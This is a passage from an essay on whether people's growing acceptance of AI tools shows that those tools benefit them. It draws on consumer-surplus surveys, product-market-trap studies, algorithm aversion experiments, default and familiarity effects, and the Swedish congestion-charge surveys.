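Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell an identical product under different tariffs, a household that picks a more expensive one makes a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Similarly, a person who pays for an AI subscription that her employer already provides has made a mistake on any view. Choosing whether to let software draft your letters is more like choosing between the apple and the chocolate bar.

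Bernheim and Rangel's P* avoids the objection because it summarizes what people choose and requires no hidden preferences, but it cannot rank Ana's options. Goldin and Reck allow that default followers may have no preference that matters for welfare. In that case, they suggest, the analysis should cover only the consistent choosers, and the company can report that three quarters of them want the feature. That may be the most defensible figure, though it covers only 40% of customers.

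A third reply defends correcting preferences. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. It argues that economists can use structural rationality to correct preferences without supposing that each of us has a flawless reasoner inside. An economist taking this approach might ask whether keeping the feature fits the other things Ana cares about, such as the tone of her letters and the hours she works. That is a sensible question, but her attitudes could fit together equally well with or without the feature. Hausman, who coined the term "preference purification", also responded to the critique. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

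The objection applies to people who would have gone along with either arrangement, but not to people who refused a system because they had their facts wrong. It seems strongest where it most weakens the argument from acceptance, since a company can move people in the first group from refusal to acceptance just by changing a setting.

### The price of giving AI up

Other economists set these problems aside and ask people who already use AI what it is worth to them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for a month in return for money. The researchers showed each person one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. They used the share of people who refused each amount to estimate how many users would want at least any given sum.

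In March 2026, the average user would have wanted $124.50 to give up generative AI for the month, up from $98 the previous July. Multiplying by 115 million users and twelve months gives an estimated consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, of about $172 billion a year. Estimates have risen quickly. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate of $97 billion for 2024. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest estimate, $183 billion for July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, as the value per user fell slightly.

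In one respect, these figures are better evidence of benefit than a satisfaction score, because they compare AI with other things that money can buy. Someone who rates a chatbot five out of five but would give it up for $2 counts for $2. The figures also show how unevenly the value is spread. The median was about $11, so half of users would give up every AI tool for a month for about that much or less, while 12% turned down $500. The total therefore depends heavily on a minority who value AI a great deal, and it may be too low because the researchers capped each person's value at $500. However, no one had to act on their answer, and people may respond differently when real money is involved.

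The estimates also come from a single frame, in which a user already has AI and considers losing it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues defend this as the right measure for something people already have. The mugs show how much the frame can matter. If one person would sell a mug for no less than $7.12 but would give up only $3.12 to get one, P* ranks the mug above any sum below $3.12 and below any sum above $7.12, but does not rank it against sums in between. An estimate based only on selling prices corresponds to the top of that range.

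A high price can also reflect what a user has lost. The survey would record the insurance clerk's dependence on her assistant as a benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not a full welfare analysis and that it leaves out effects including addiction and the loss of expertise.

### Products that people use and would rather nobody had

The survey question has another limitation, which would remain even if every user were perfectly informed and consistent. It asks what a person would want in exchange for giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. For some products, that is very different from asking whether she is glad the product exists.

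Suppose a student's wellbeing is 10 out of 10 when nobody at her university has a certain app. If everyone else gets it and she does not, she misses invitations and her wellbeing drops to 4. If she gets it too, her wellbeing rises to 7. Because 7 is better than 4, she will use the app and would want a good deal of money to give it up, even though she would be best off if it had never existed.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, call this a product market trap and tested for it in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others kept using it. They then asked users the same question, but told them to suppose that the other participants at their university would also be asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked how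 much students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants at their university, including themselves, deactivate together.

| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to quit when others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who put a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |

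A measure based on individual choices would therefore put TikTok's benefit at $55 per user, even though the average user would pay $24 for nobody to have it. Together, these sums imply that the average user would be about $79 worse off without TikTok while others have it than if nobody had it. TikTok does this harm to people who stay off it, and users remain on it to avoid the harm.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), an earlier version of the work, explains that the researchers attached real stakes to the answers by promising to carry out the joint deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university. Only 5% of respondents wanted to live in a world without map apps, which nobody uses for fear of being left out, so it is unlikely that the students were merely expressing a dislike of technology. The size of the effect is less certain. When asked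 directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, about half the share implied by their payments. For Instagram, the share was 57%, higher than the payments implied. College students may also feel social pressure more strongly than other people.

AI tools may create similar traps wherever people compete. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child. Parents gave a price for each of four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average price was more than 60% higher in the 80% case than in the 20% case. Yet 44% of parents said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI.

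The researchers told a random half of the parents about a field experiment in which students who had learned with AI scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when tested without it. Of the parents who were told, 57% preferred that no student use AI, but they were willing to pay about as much for the subscription as parents who weren't told. One parent wrote of letting a son use AI "so he can keep up with his peers".

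In further experiments, the researchers told parents that more teenagers used AI. Parents did not rate its quality reliably higher, and they were no less likely to support a ban. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that parents take wide use as a sign that AI works well. But the trap does not explain all of the demand. Parents were willing to pay something even when only 20% of other teenagers used AI, and a majority of those who had not read about the risk did not want a ban.

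Unlike Ana, a parent who buys the subscription and supports a ban has made two choices that do not conflict. She buys the subscription for her own child, given what other children do, while the ban would apply to all children at once. Revealed preference gives the correct answer about her own child, but it is an error to use it to answer the question about all children. No amount of experience with the product would remove that error, and acceptance could keep rising as more families joined, even if each new family left all the others slightly worse off.

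People can also end up worse off without any rivalry between them. In *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, Ben-Porat models a chatbot that competes with a forum such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. A forum is more useful when more people take part, so each person who turns to the chatbot makes the forum less useful for the rest. In some cases in the model, all users would be better off if the chatbot did not exist, much as opening a new road can make every driver's journey longer in the traffic paradox that gives the paper its name. The model shows that this outcome is mathematically possible, but not how often it happens.

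Many uses of AI probably resemble maps more than Instagram. A man who asks a chatbot how to fix his boiler gains nothing at his neighbour's expense, so the price he would want for giving up the chatbot is a fair guide to how much it benefits him. That price is a much less reliable guide for essay help, job applications and office work under a quota, where people pay partly to avoid falling behind. A company could find out which kind of product it sells by asking users how much they would want to be paid to give up the assistant if their competitors kept it, and how much if their competitors gave it up too.

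## Learning from experience: the algorithm aversion and appreciation experiments

A man who uses a chatbot for help with his boiler might name a price for giving it up, but that price is a fair guide to the chatbot's value only if he can tell good advice from bad. The argument from acceptance also depends on users being able to tell the difference. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people learn how well a system works by using it. They usually study forecasting algorithms, because they can score a forecast against the true answer.

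### Turning away from a better forecaster

In the best-known of these experiments, experience made people less willing to use a system that would have helped them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play a university admissions officer and predict how well real business students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same details.

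The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made predictions about 15 students and learned the true result after each. Another saw the model's predictions and the true results. A third made their own predictions and saw the model's as well as the true results, and the last skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's about ten more students would determine their bonus of up to $10.

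Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model and $1.38 by using their own predictions. Yet people who had seen the model make predictions chose it less often than people who hadn't. Across five experiments of this kind, 741 people saw both the model and a human make forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model do better. As a group, the 741 were still among the least likely to choose the model. The result held even in a task where the humans' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

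This preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs at least as well is called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues attributed it to people losing confidence more readily in an algorithm than in a human after seeing mistakes. In all four experiments that varied what people saw, seeing the model err lowered their confidence in it, but seeing a human err lowered confidence in the human reliably in only one.

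In the largest experiment, 1,036 people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had watched it expected about 15. The true figure was 6. Watching the model gave people a more accurate idea of how often it was exactly right, but also made them more likely to bet on a worse forecaster. They had to compare the model with the alternative to choose well, and a disappointed user may be comparing it with perfection instead.

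The participants were also not wary of the model at first, since those who had seen neither forecaster perform chose it more often than the human. Using the model put people off it, even though it would have made them money, which is the opposite of what the argument from acceptance describes.

### Approval without added accuracy

Dietvorst and colleagues then looked for a way to make people more willing to use algorithms. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the working paper for an article published in 2018, they asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentile scores on a mathematics test. They told participants that a model was available and that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

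The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a later experiment, 71% of people chose the model when they could move its forecasts by either 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% chose it when they could move them by 2. Among people who could change nothing, 47% chose it. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little to correct a forecast that is off by 17.5, so people must have mainly liked being able to adjust the forecasts at all.

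People who could make adjustments earned more because more of them used the model, which was better than their own judgment. A feature that does almost nothing for accuracy can therefore benefit users by persuading them to rely on a good system. It might also persuade them to rely on a bad one, but Dietvorst and colleagues tested only models that outperformed their users, and say they can't be sure that people would accept a much worse one.

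In their last experiment, the researchers assigned 818 people to make ten forecasts in one of three ways: using the model's numbers unchanged, adjusting them by up to 10 percentiles, or using them however they liked. People who had to leave the numbers unchanged were the least satisfied, yet they made smaller errors than people who could use them freely. They were also the only group whose satisfaction fell significantly when the researchers told them how well they had done. Being able to adjust the forecasts had made the other groups' satisfaction less sensitive to results, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how well they did.

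Control may not have the same effect in every system. Kilburn and Jackson (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, found that letting people customize a decision aid did not significantly change their trust in it, while prior experience reduced trust.

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found a small average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm had a larger average effect, 0.55, than changing the algorithm or its users. The researchers thought the most promising changes included telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

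Neither remedy improves the algorithm. That is fine when people are wrongly avoiding a good system, since the aim is to get them to use it. But a company that adopts these remedies cannot treat the resulting rise in acceptance as evidence that its system is good. Telling people about other users' approval is a particular problem, because each new user's approval then partly repeats the approval of earlier ones.

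### Preferring the algorithm from the start

Many later writers cited the 2015 experiments as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm appreciation*, 2019) pointed out that the experiments were about people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes. When they tested people who had not, they found that those people preferred algorithms.

In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier study. They measured how far each person moved towards it:

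weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses that the man weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, a weight of 0.45. That was the average when people believed the advice came from an algorithm. When they believed it came from other people, the average was 0.30, which would bring the same person's estimate only to 149. The man weighed 164 pounds, so relying more on the advice made estimates more accurate.

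Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people predicted the chart positions of songs and how attractive one stranger would find another. The preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who make forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. When the researchers described the attraction experiment to 119 academics, the academics on average wrongly predicted that participants would give more weight to advice from people.

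Because the advice was identical, the difference came from the label alone. Such a label can also raise trust in bad advice. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of economic experiments, describes one by Chevrier and colleagues in which people were more likely to follow poor advice when it came from an algorithm, and earned less as a result. People's feelings about the alternative can also make them favor an algorithm. *Till Tech Do Us Part* reports that fear of betrayal made people less willing to delegate to a human financial expert but had no such effect with an algorithm. Avoiding the human expert cut their later earnings by 20%.

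*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pools 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to explain when people prefer AI and when they prefer humans. People preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations on average, when they saw it as more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. When either condition failed, they preferred humans by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. These results are compatible with the small overall reluctance that Li, Lai and Wang found, since preferences in opposite directions partly cancel out.

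The effects vary widely around these averages. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, about 80% of new studies under the two favourable conditions should find an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find a mild preference for humans. The pooled articles date from 2000 to 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The more important limitation for the argument from acceptance is that both conditions concern what people believe about AI. A reputation for capability raises acceptance whether or not the system is capable. Experience would correct undeserved reputations if people learned the right things from it, but people making a single decision in a laboratory have little chance to learn.

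### Learning to prefer the worse adviser

*Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 participants in total, who were recruited online and paid according to their choices. They chose repeatedly between lotteries without being told the odds or the prizes, so they had to learn from the results which option was better and whose advice to follow when advisers disagreed.

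The researchers first asked people who had experience with the lotteries what they would advise. These people tended to recommend the option that pays better most of the time, even when it pays worse on average. Such an option might win a little on most rounds but occasionally lose a lot.

In the other four studies, new participants could follow this human advice or an algorithm's. Some algorithms recommended the option that paid best on average, while others recommended the one that paid better most of the time. Participants learned to prefer whichever adviser, human or algorithm, steered them more strongly towards options that were better most of the time. This often overturned their initial preference for a human or an algorithm.

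Someone who at first distrusts algorithms can therefore come to prefer one after seeing its real results. If that algorithm produces frequent small wins at the expense of a better average payoff, she is wrong to prefer it, even though nobody has flattered her or made it the default. People may also abandon an algorithm that maximizes their average payoff for a human whose advice costs them money.

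Arithmetic shows how easily this can happen. Suppose an AI tool fills in tax returns for bookkeepers. On 95% of returns it saves an hour. On the other 5% it makes a mistake that takes 30 hours to put right. The average effect per return is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55 hours

so the tool wastes about half an hour each time. But the chance of doing ten returns without a costly mistake is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. After ten returns, most bookkeepers have saved ten hours and have never seen the tool fail.

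| Returns completed | Bookkeepers who have seen no costly mistake | Bookkeepers who have saved time overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 60% |
| 20 | 36% | 36% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% |
| 100 | 1% | 26% |
| 200 | Almost none | 12% |

Two errors can lead a bookkeeper to approve of this tool. One is relying on a small sample. After ten returns with no problems, she concludes that there won't be any. More use corrects this error, but slowly. After 100 returns, a quarter of bookkeepers are still ahead by luck.

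The other error is to count successes without weighing them, and more use does not correct it. After 200 returns, a typical bookkeeper has had about 190 good results and 10 bad ones. She can correctly conclude that the tool usually helps, and be more certain of it than she was after ten returns. But she has to add up the hours to see that she has lost time overall. Either error could produce the preference that the five studies found.

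Selection makes this problem worse. Suppose 100 bookkeepers start using the tool and each gives it up after the first serious mistake. After ten returns, about 60 remain and have saved 600 hours between them, while the 40 who left have lost about 1,040 hours. A survey of current users would include only the 60, who are satisfied and accurately remember that the tool has always worked for them.

A tool that checks contracts might have the opposite pattern. On 95% of contracts, the user loses an hour to pointless checking, and on 5% the tool catches a problem that would have taken 30 hours to fix. It saves an average of 0.55 hours per contract, but after ten contracts, 60% of users have only lost time.

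If people accept a tool whenever it has saved them time so far, 60% will accept the harmful tax tool after ten uses, but only 40% will accept the helpful contract tool. The likelihood ratio of acceptance is therefore 40/60, or 0.67. If the two kinds of tool are equally common, one user's acceptance should reduce the probability that a tool is helpful from 50% to 40%, even though every user reports honestly and remembers everything correctly.

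How much of this applies to AI depends on how a system's harms are spread across its uses. Users notice the small, regular harm of a tool that makes dull jokes, but a tool that drafts contracts, gives medical advice or writes security code may do most of its harm in a few bad cases. The lotteries were also simpler than most uses of AI, because participants could see what they had won or lost. The pattern in the five studies depended on how easily participants could tell which adviser was better most of the time. When people can't easily tell, they may keep the preference they started with.

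The advice from experienced participants also bears on Mill's view that people who have tried two pleasures are the best judges between them. These participants had tried the options, and many recommended the worse one. A newcomer who asks them for advice or reads their reviews may come to share their mistake.

Companies can detect losses that individual users can't. If bookkeepers complete 10,000 returns with the tax tool, they will run into about 500 serious mistakes and lose close to 5,500 hours overall. The company can work this out if it records how much time the tool saved or lost on each return. It won't find out by asking users after their first ten returns whether they would recommend the tool.

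### When experience teaches

In some experiments, people learn to use a good algorithm. In *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict in each of 40 rounds whether a share price would rise or fall. They could use an algorithm that was right 70% of the time, which was better than most did on their own. Participants learned the result after every round and earned money for being right. Over time, they judged their own ability more accurately and used the algorithm more.

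This task made learning easy. Suppose someone guessing alone is right half the time. The algorithm will have more correct answers than she does about 75% of the time after ten rounds, and about 96% after forty. Every error also matters equally, so counting errors is the right way to compare forecasters. That method doesn't suit the tax tool, and a user can have a false impression of it even after 200 returns.

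The contrast with the 2015 experiments is harder to explain, since those participants also saw true results after each forecast. One possible reason is that a prediction of a share price's direction is either right or wrong, whereas a prediction of a percentile is nearly always off by some amount. In the admissions task, the model was off by about 23 percentiles on average and the participants by about 27, a difference that is hard to notice across 15 students. That cannot be the whole explanation, because people also turned away from the model in the airline task, where its advantage was large.

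People are most likely to learn a system's value from experience when its outcomes are prompt, visible and representative. Prompt outcomes let users connect a result with the advice behind it. A programmer can run the code an assistant has written and see at once whether it works, which may be why the San Diego students' trust in Copilot followed its successes and failures fairly closely. A woman who takes a chatbot's advice on her pension may wait thirty years for the result, and by then other advice and luck will also have affected it. Even at the end of a session, users sometimes misjudge how much a chatbot has helped them.

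Visibility is a problem because people often see the outcome of only one of their options. Workplace Insight's *Even when machines make better decisions than humans, people still override them* describes a study in which people's trust in a machine rose when they followed its recommendation and it proved correct, but stayed the same when they took no further action and never found out whether it had been right. Similarly, a mechanic might ignore a warning about a part that would have lasted another year, then replace the part as a routine precaution and never learn that the warning was false. He will come to trust the machine too much if outcomes are hidden mainly when it is wrong, and too little if they are hidden mainly when it is right.

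Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied ridesharing drivers on a large Asian platform whose algorithm recommends where to go next. Drivers followed the recommendations less when these contradicted their own experience of that place and time, or when other drivers were doing something else. Drivers who had more experience, and those who had had good results with the algorithm, copied their peers less and followed the algorithm more.

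Some of that is probably learning, but a driver who goes to the airport sees only what he earns there, not what he would have earned downtown. The platform also designed the algorithm to make the whole system efficient rather than to maximize each driver's income. It may send a driver to a quiet suburb so that customers there wait less. He may have good reason to refuse, and may lose money without knowing it if he complies. Liu and colleagues note that drivers' incentives are hard to align with the system's aims. Wider adoption is therefore better evidence that the algorithm serves the platform than that it serves the drivers.

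The outcomes users see also have to be representative of how the system performs over the long run. Rare losses can make them unrepresentative, and so can luck. Irlenbusch cites Germann and Merkle's finding that investors care more about returns than about whether a person or an algorithm produces them. The investors in that study did not generally dislike algorithms, but they struggled to distinguish skill from luck, so they were slow to switch to the algorithms that performed better. Someone who tries a good tool in a bad week may reject it permanently and so gather no further evidence that could change her mind.

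Good feedback does not guarantee learning either. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) sold participants stock forecasts from algorithms, financial experts and peers. People offered the most for the algorithm's forecasts, which were no more accurate than the others, and the advice did not earn back what they paid for it. In a second experiment, the researchers showed participants how good the advice had been and how much they had gained or lost by buying it, and let them revise their offers repeatedly, but participants kept overpaying. This is the most direct evidence here against assuming that a price is fair because people still pay it after experience.

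Irlenbusch argues that use and acceptance alone can't show whether people rely on AI to the right degree, because people can go on overvaluing or undervaluing a system. Researchers have to compare reliance with separate evidence of how well the system performs. Performance feedback also seems to help users more than technical explanation. In one hiring study in the review, explaining how an algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics did not make managers more willing to use it, but showing them their own mistakes did.

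Irlenbusch therefore recommends showing users evidence of how an AI performs compared with realistic alternatives, including human judgment. For the tax tool, the company could tell each bookkeeper that one return in twenty takes 30 hours to fix, and tell her how often bookkeepers make mistakes of that size without the tool. She could then use evidence from thousands of returns, rather than only her own ten, to decide whether to keep it.

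## Defaults, familiarity and rationalization

The bookkeeper who likes a harmful tax tool has at least learned that it usually saves her an hour. Acceptance can also rise through defaults, mere familiarity, habituation or rationalization, without people learning anything about what a system does for them. Psychologists have studied all four in experiments, but still disagree about how large the effects are and what causes them. The most detailed evidence from outside the laboratory concerns road charges in Sweden, where researchers tried to estimate how much each possible cause contributed to a rise in acceptance.

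### Leaving things as they are

In a 2003 experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When they had to opt out, 82% remained donors. A third group had to choose without any default, and 79% of them chose to donate, which suggests that the opt-in rule lowered the donation rate. A company could use the same method to find out which default setting of an AI feature distorts its customers' choices.

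Defaults work in at least three ways. Changing a setting takes effort, people may read the default as advice, and giving up something they already have can feel like a loss. Effort alone can keep people using a feature without changing their attitude toward it. A manager who never opens the settings menu counts as a user of every feature her email provider turns on, whatever she thinks of them. The feeling of loss can also change people's attitudes, which may be why the students who owned mugs valued them so highly.

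Researchers disagree about how much of this is a mistake. Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein argued in 2006 that following a default is often sensible, because people tend to set defaults they would recommend. In their experiments, people who favoured organ donation were more likely to make it the default, and others correctly took a default as a sign of what the person who set it favoured. On this view, a nurse who leaves an AI assistant on is trusting whoever turned it on. That may be reasonable if her hospital tested the assistant first, and less so if the vendor set the default to increase its user numbers. In both cases, her acceptance adds no evidence beyond that person's or organization's judgment.

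### Familiarity and fading annoyance

Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that people can come to like things merely by seeing them repeatedly. Participants saw invented words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of men's faces, some 25 times and others rarely or never. They guessed more favourable meanings for the words and characters they had seen more often, and expected to like the men whose faces they had seen more often. The words and characters offered participants no benefits to discover.

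Researchers dispute how far this mere exposure effect extends. Later experiments found that liking often rises over the first exposures and then levels off or falls, perhaps because people get bored. Philip Brickman and colleagues reported in 1972 that repetition could make people like something less if they had disliked it from the start. Mere exposure therefore better explains growing acceptance among people who at first found AI strange than among people who found it objectionable.

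In the classic 1966 study of habituation, Richard Thompson and William Spencer described how repeated mild shocks to a cat's leg produced weaker and weaker reflexes. A strong shock elsewhere restored the reflex, so the muscle had not simply tired. Habituation to an annoying product is harder to establish because researchers usually have only people's ratings. If someone rates an assistant's interruptions 8 out of 10 for annoyance in the first week and 4 in the sixth, they may be less annoyed, or they may have since met a worse assistant and now use the scale differently.

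Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis found in 2008 that an irritating noise bothered people more after a break than if they had listened to it continuously. A company could similarly turn an assistant's interruptions off for a week and then turn them back on. If users' annoyance returned to its original level, they had probably grown used to the interruptions without coming to find them useful.

People do not get used to everything. Neil Weinstein interviewed residents near a new American highway four months after it opened and again a year later, and found that the noise annoyed them as much as before. When annoyance does fade, a hedonist should count that as an improvement over the first week. But the improvement only removes a harm that the system caused, and the user may be no better off than before she had the system.

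### Coming to prefer what one chose

In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products and then let them choose one of two to keep. When they rated the two again, they tended to score the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists took this as evidence that people adjust their attitudes to justify their choices. If that is right, a customer who decides to keep an AI feature may like it more because she kept it.

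For half a century most psychologists accepted this reading. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same result could occur even if nobody's attitude changed. Suppose a woman likes the toaster at 6 out of 10 and the lamp at 4, but ratings are imprecise and she first gives both a 5. She will probably choose the toaster, because she likes it more. If her second ratings happen to be accurate, the toaster rises to 6 and the lamp falls to 4. The gap has grown by two points, but her choice only reflected a preference that the first ratings had missed.

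Chen and Risen tested this by having some participants rate everything twice before they chose. Between the first and second ratings, the gap between the item they would later choose and the one they would reject still widened, even though they had not yet chosen. Experimenters therefore have to compare the change in ratings after a choice with the change in a group that chooses only after rating everything twice.

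Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan used a different solution the same year. Participants believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed on a screen too quickly to read. The researchers had assigned the "choice" in advance, so it could not reflect the participants' preferences. Participants rated a destination higher after supposedly choosing it, but not when they knew a computer had picked it. Later experiments that avoid the problem Chen and Risen identified also tend to find a real effect, so choosing probably does change attitudes, but by less than Brehm's method suggested.

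### How Stockholm came to accept its congestion charge

Stockholm introduced its congestion charge in January 2006 as a trial, which the small Green Party had demanded in return for supporting the national government. Drivers paid to cross a line around the inner city on weekdays, at a price that varied by time of day. The city's mayor had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce such a charge, and newspapers were overwhelmingly hostile to it. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, traced public opinion through six surveys between 2004 and 2011 that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge.

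Excluding "don't know" answers, support for the charge fell from 43% in 2004 to 34% just before the trial, then rose to 53% after four months of charging. The charge was working, since traffic across the charging line settled about 22% below its 2005 level and congestion fell by 30–50%. The city suspended the charge before a referendum in September 2006, in which 53% voted to keep it, and brought it back in 2007. Support reached 65% that year and 68% in 2011.

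Eliasson found little evidence that people came to support the charge because they saw traffic improve. The share who believed it reduced congestion rose somewhat in 2006, stayed the same in 2007 while support grew by another 12 points, and by 2010 was back to roughly its 2004 level. But support was still much higher than in 2004. The surveys show that support rose among people who held the same beliefs about the charge's effect, and also among drivers who often paid.

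| Group | Support at its lowest | Later support |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 34% | 68% |
| People who thought the charge had large benefits | 63% | 90% |
| People who thought it had some benefits | 35% | 77% |
| Car owners who often paid it | 15% | 53% |

Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. They didn't believe traffic had improved, so they cannot have been responding to an improvement. Some may have changed their minds because problems they had feared, such as crowded trains or technical failures, never happened. Eliasson accepts that this played a part but doubts that it can explain why support rose by a similar amount among people who paid often and people who never paid.

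Schuitema and colleagues credited the rise in support to people's experience of the benefits, but they questioned people only before and after the trial. Beliefs and support did improve together over those months, so learning may explain part of the first jump. It explains the later growth poorly. *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* (2008) offers a third account, in which people learned little about traffic but came to see what the charge meant for their own well-being. If that is right, the change was informative after all, because people who found the charge easy to live with had learned something about their own interests.

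People's memories do not help us decide between these accounts. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* reports, from Eliasson's earlier work, that more than half of those asked said they had not changed their minds. Those answers could be accurate, because the share of all respondents who would vote yes rose by 19 points between 2005 and 2006, from 30% to 49%, so as many as 81% could have kept the same view throughout.

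In 2006, 29% of respondents were yes-voters who said they had become more positive that year. In Eliasson's 2007 survey, only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006. That is less than half the share who had reported a change at the time, and it is also below 19%, the minimum share who must have switched to yes.

Drivers remembered their behavior just as poorly. Their reports of driving less imply that traffic fell by 5–10%, but private car trips across the line fell by about 30%. Travel varies so much from week to week that many people probably never noticed giving up a trip. A company that asks customers whether their opinion of an AI assistant has improved, or how they worked before they had it, is likely to get equally unreliable answers, so it has to ask about their opinions and working habits before it introduces the assistant.

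### Dividing up the rise in Gothenburg

Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in January 2013, and this time researchers planned their surveys to find out why attitudes change. For *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (2016), Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton sent postal questionnaires to residents before and after the charge began. They considered several explanations: benefits and costs that differed from what people expected, approval of how the city would spend the revenue, a new way of thinking about the charge, and changes in wider attitudes to the environment, fairness, taxes and pricing. They concluded that status quo bias was the dominant cause of the rise in support. Some of the other factors contributed, but larger-than-expected benefits did not.

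*Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2017), a separate analysis of the same surveys, shows how researchers can tell such explanations apart. In November 2012, 1,582 people responded, followed by a new sample of 1,426 in November 2013. Support rose from 33% to 50%, excluding the undecided. A factor can explain this rise only if the factor itself or its effect on people's votes changed between the surveys, and each explanation predicts a different change.

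| Possible explanation | What the surveys should show | What they showed |
|---|---|---|
| People's values changed | Different average answers on nature, taxes and fairness | Answers were mostly stable |
| People saw the charge in a new light, such as an environmental measure instead of a tax | Those values predict votes differently | They predicted votes in much the same way |
| Paying turned out to matter less than expected | Frequent payers oppose the charge less strongly relative to others | The effect of paying was about the same |
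| People favour whatever is in place | People with the same values and payments become more favourable | They did |

The last result comes from a statistical model that gives each person a score based on four underlying attitudes and how often she pays. A higher score makes a yes more likely, and the chance that she answers "probably yes" or "certainly yes" is

chance of yes = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(cut-off − score))

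The cut-off for a yes was 0.91 in 2012 and 0.28 in 2013. For someone with a score of zero, the chance of a yes therefore rose from 29% to 43%, although neither her attitudes nor her payments had changed. Her chance of a no fell from 50% to 33%. In the model, this shift accounts for nearly all of the change in the city's opinion.

Calling the shift status quo bias is an inference, because the model measures it only as what remains after accounting for everything else. Anything the questionnaires missed that made the whole city friendlier to the charge, such as relief that the roads had not descended into chaos, would look the same in the model. Hess and Börjesson also surveyed different people each year, so they could not tell who had changed their mind. But their comparison with other cities strengthens the inference. Similar attitudes shaped people's votes in Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon,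 but support was higher where a charge already existed. Börjesson summarized the conclusion in KTH's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging* (2014) as "people opposing new things; but once it's there, they accept it".

Gothenburg also offers an estimate, rare in this field, of whether the people who came to accept a policy were better off with it. In *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, Börjesson estimates that most residents suffered a net loss, because many depended on their cars and there was less congestion to relieve. The charge benefited society overall if its revenue is counted as a gain, but most of that revenue went to a rail tunnel that mainly helps commuters from outside the city and is worth less than half its cost. In Stockholm, by contrast, travellers were slightly better off.

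Support nevertheless rose by almost the same amount in the two cities, 19 points in Stockholm and 17 in Gothenburg. Two cities are too few to estimate a likelihood ratio, but these two suggest one close to 1. The cities differed more in their level of support than in how much it rose. Stockholm voted to keep its charge, while 55% of Gothenburg's voters in 2014 wanted to abolish theirs. Gothenburg's politicians kept it because they needed the money for the tunnel. Part of the difference in support existed before either charge began, so the level of support is also an imperfect measure of benefit.

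### Changes that people did not come to accept

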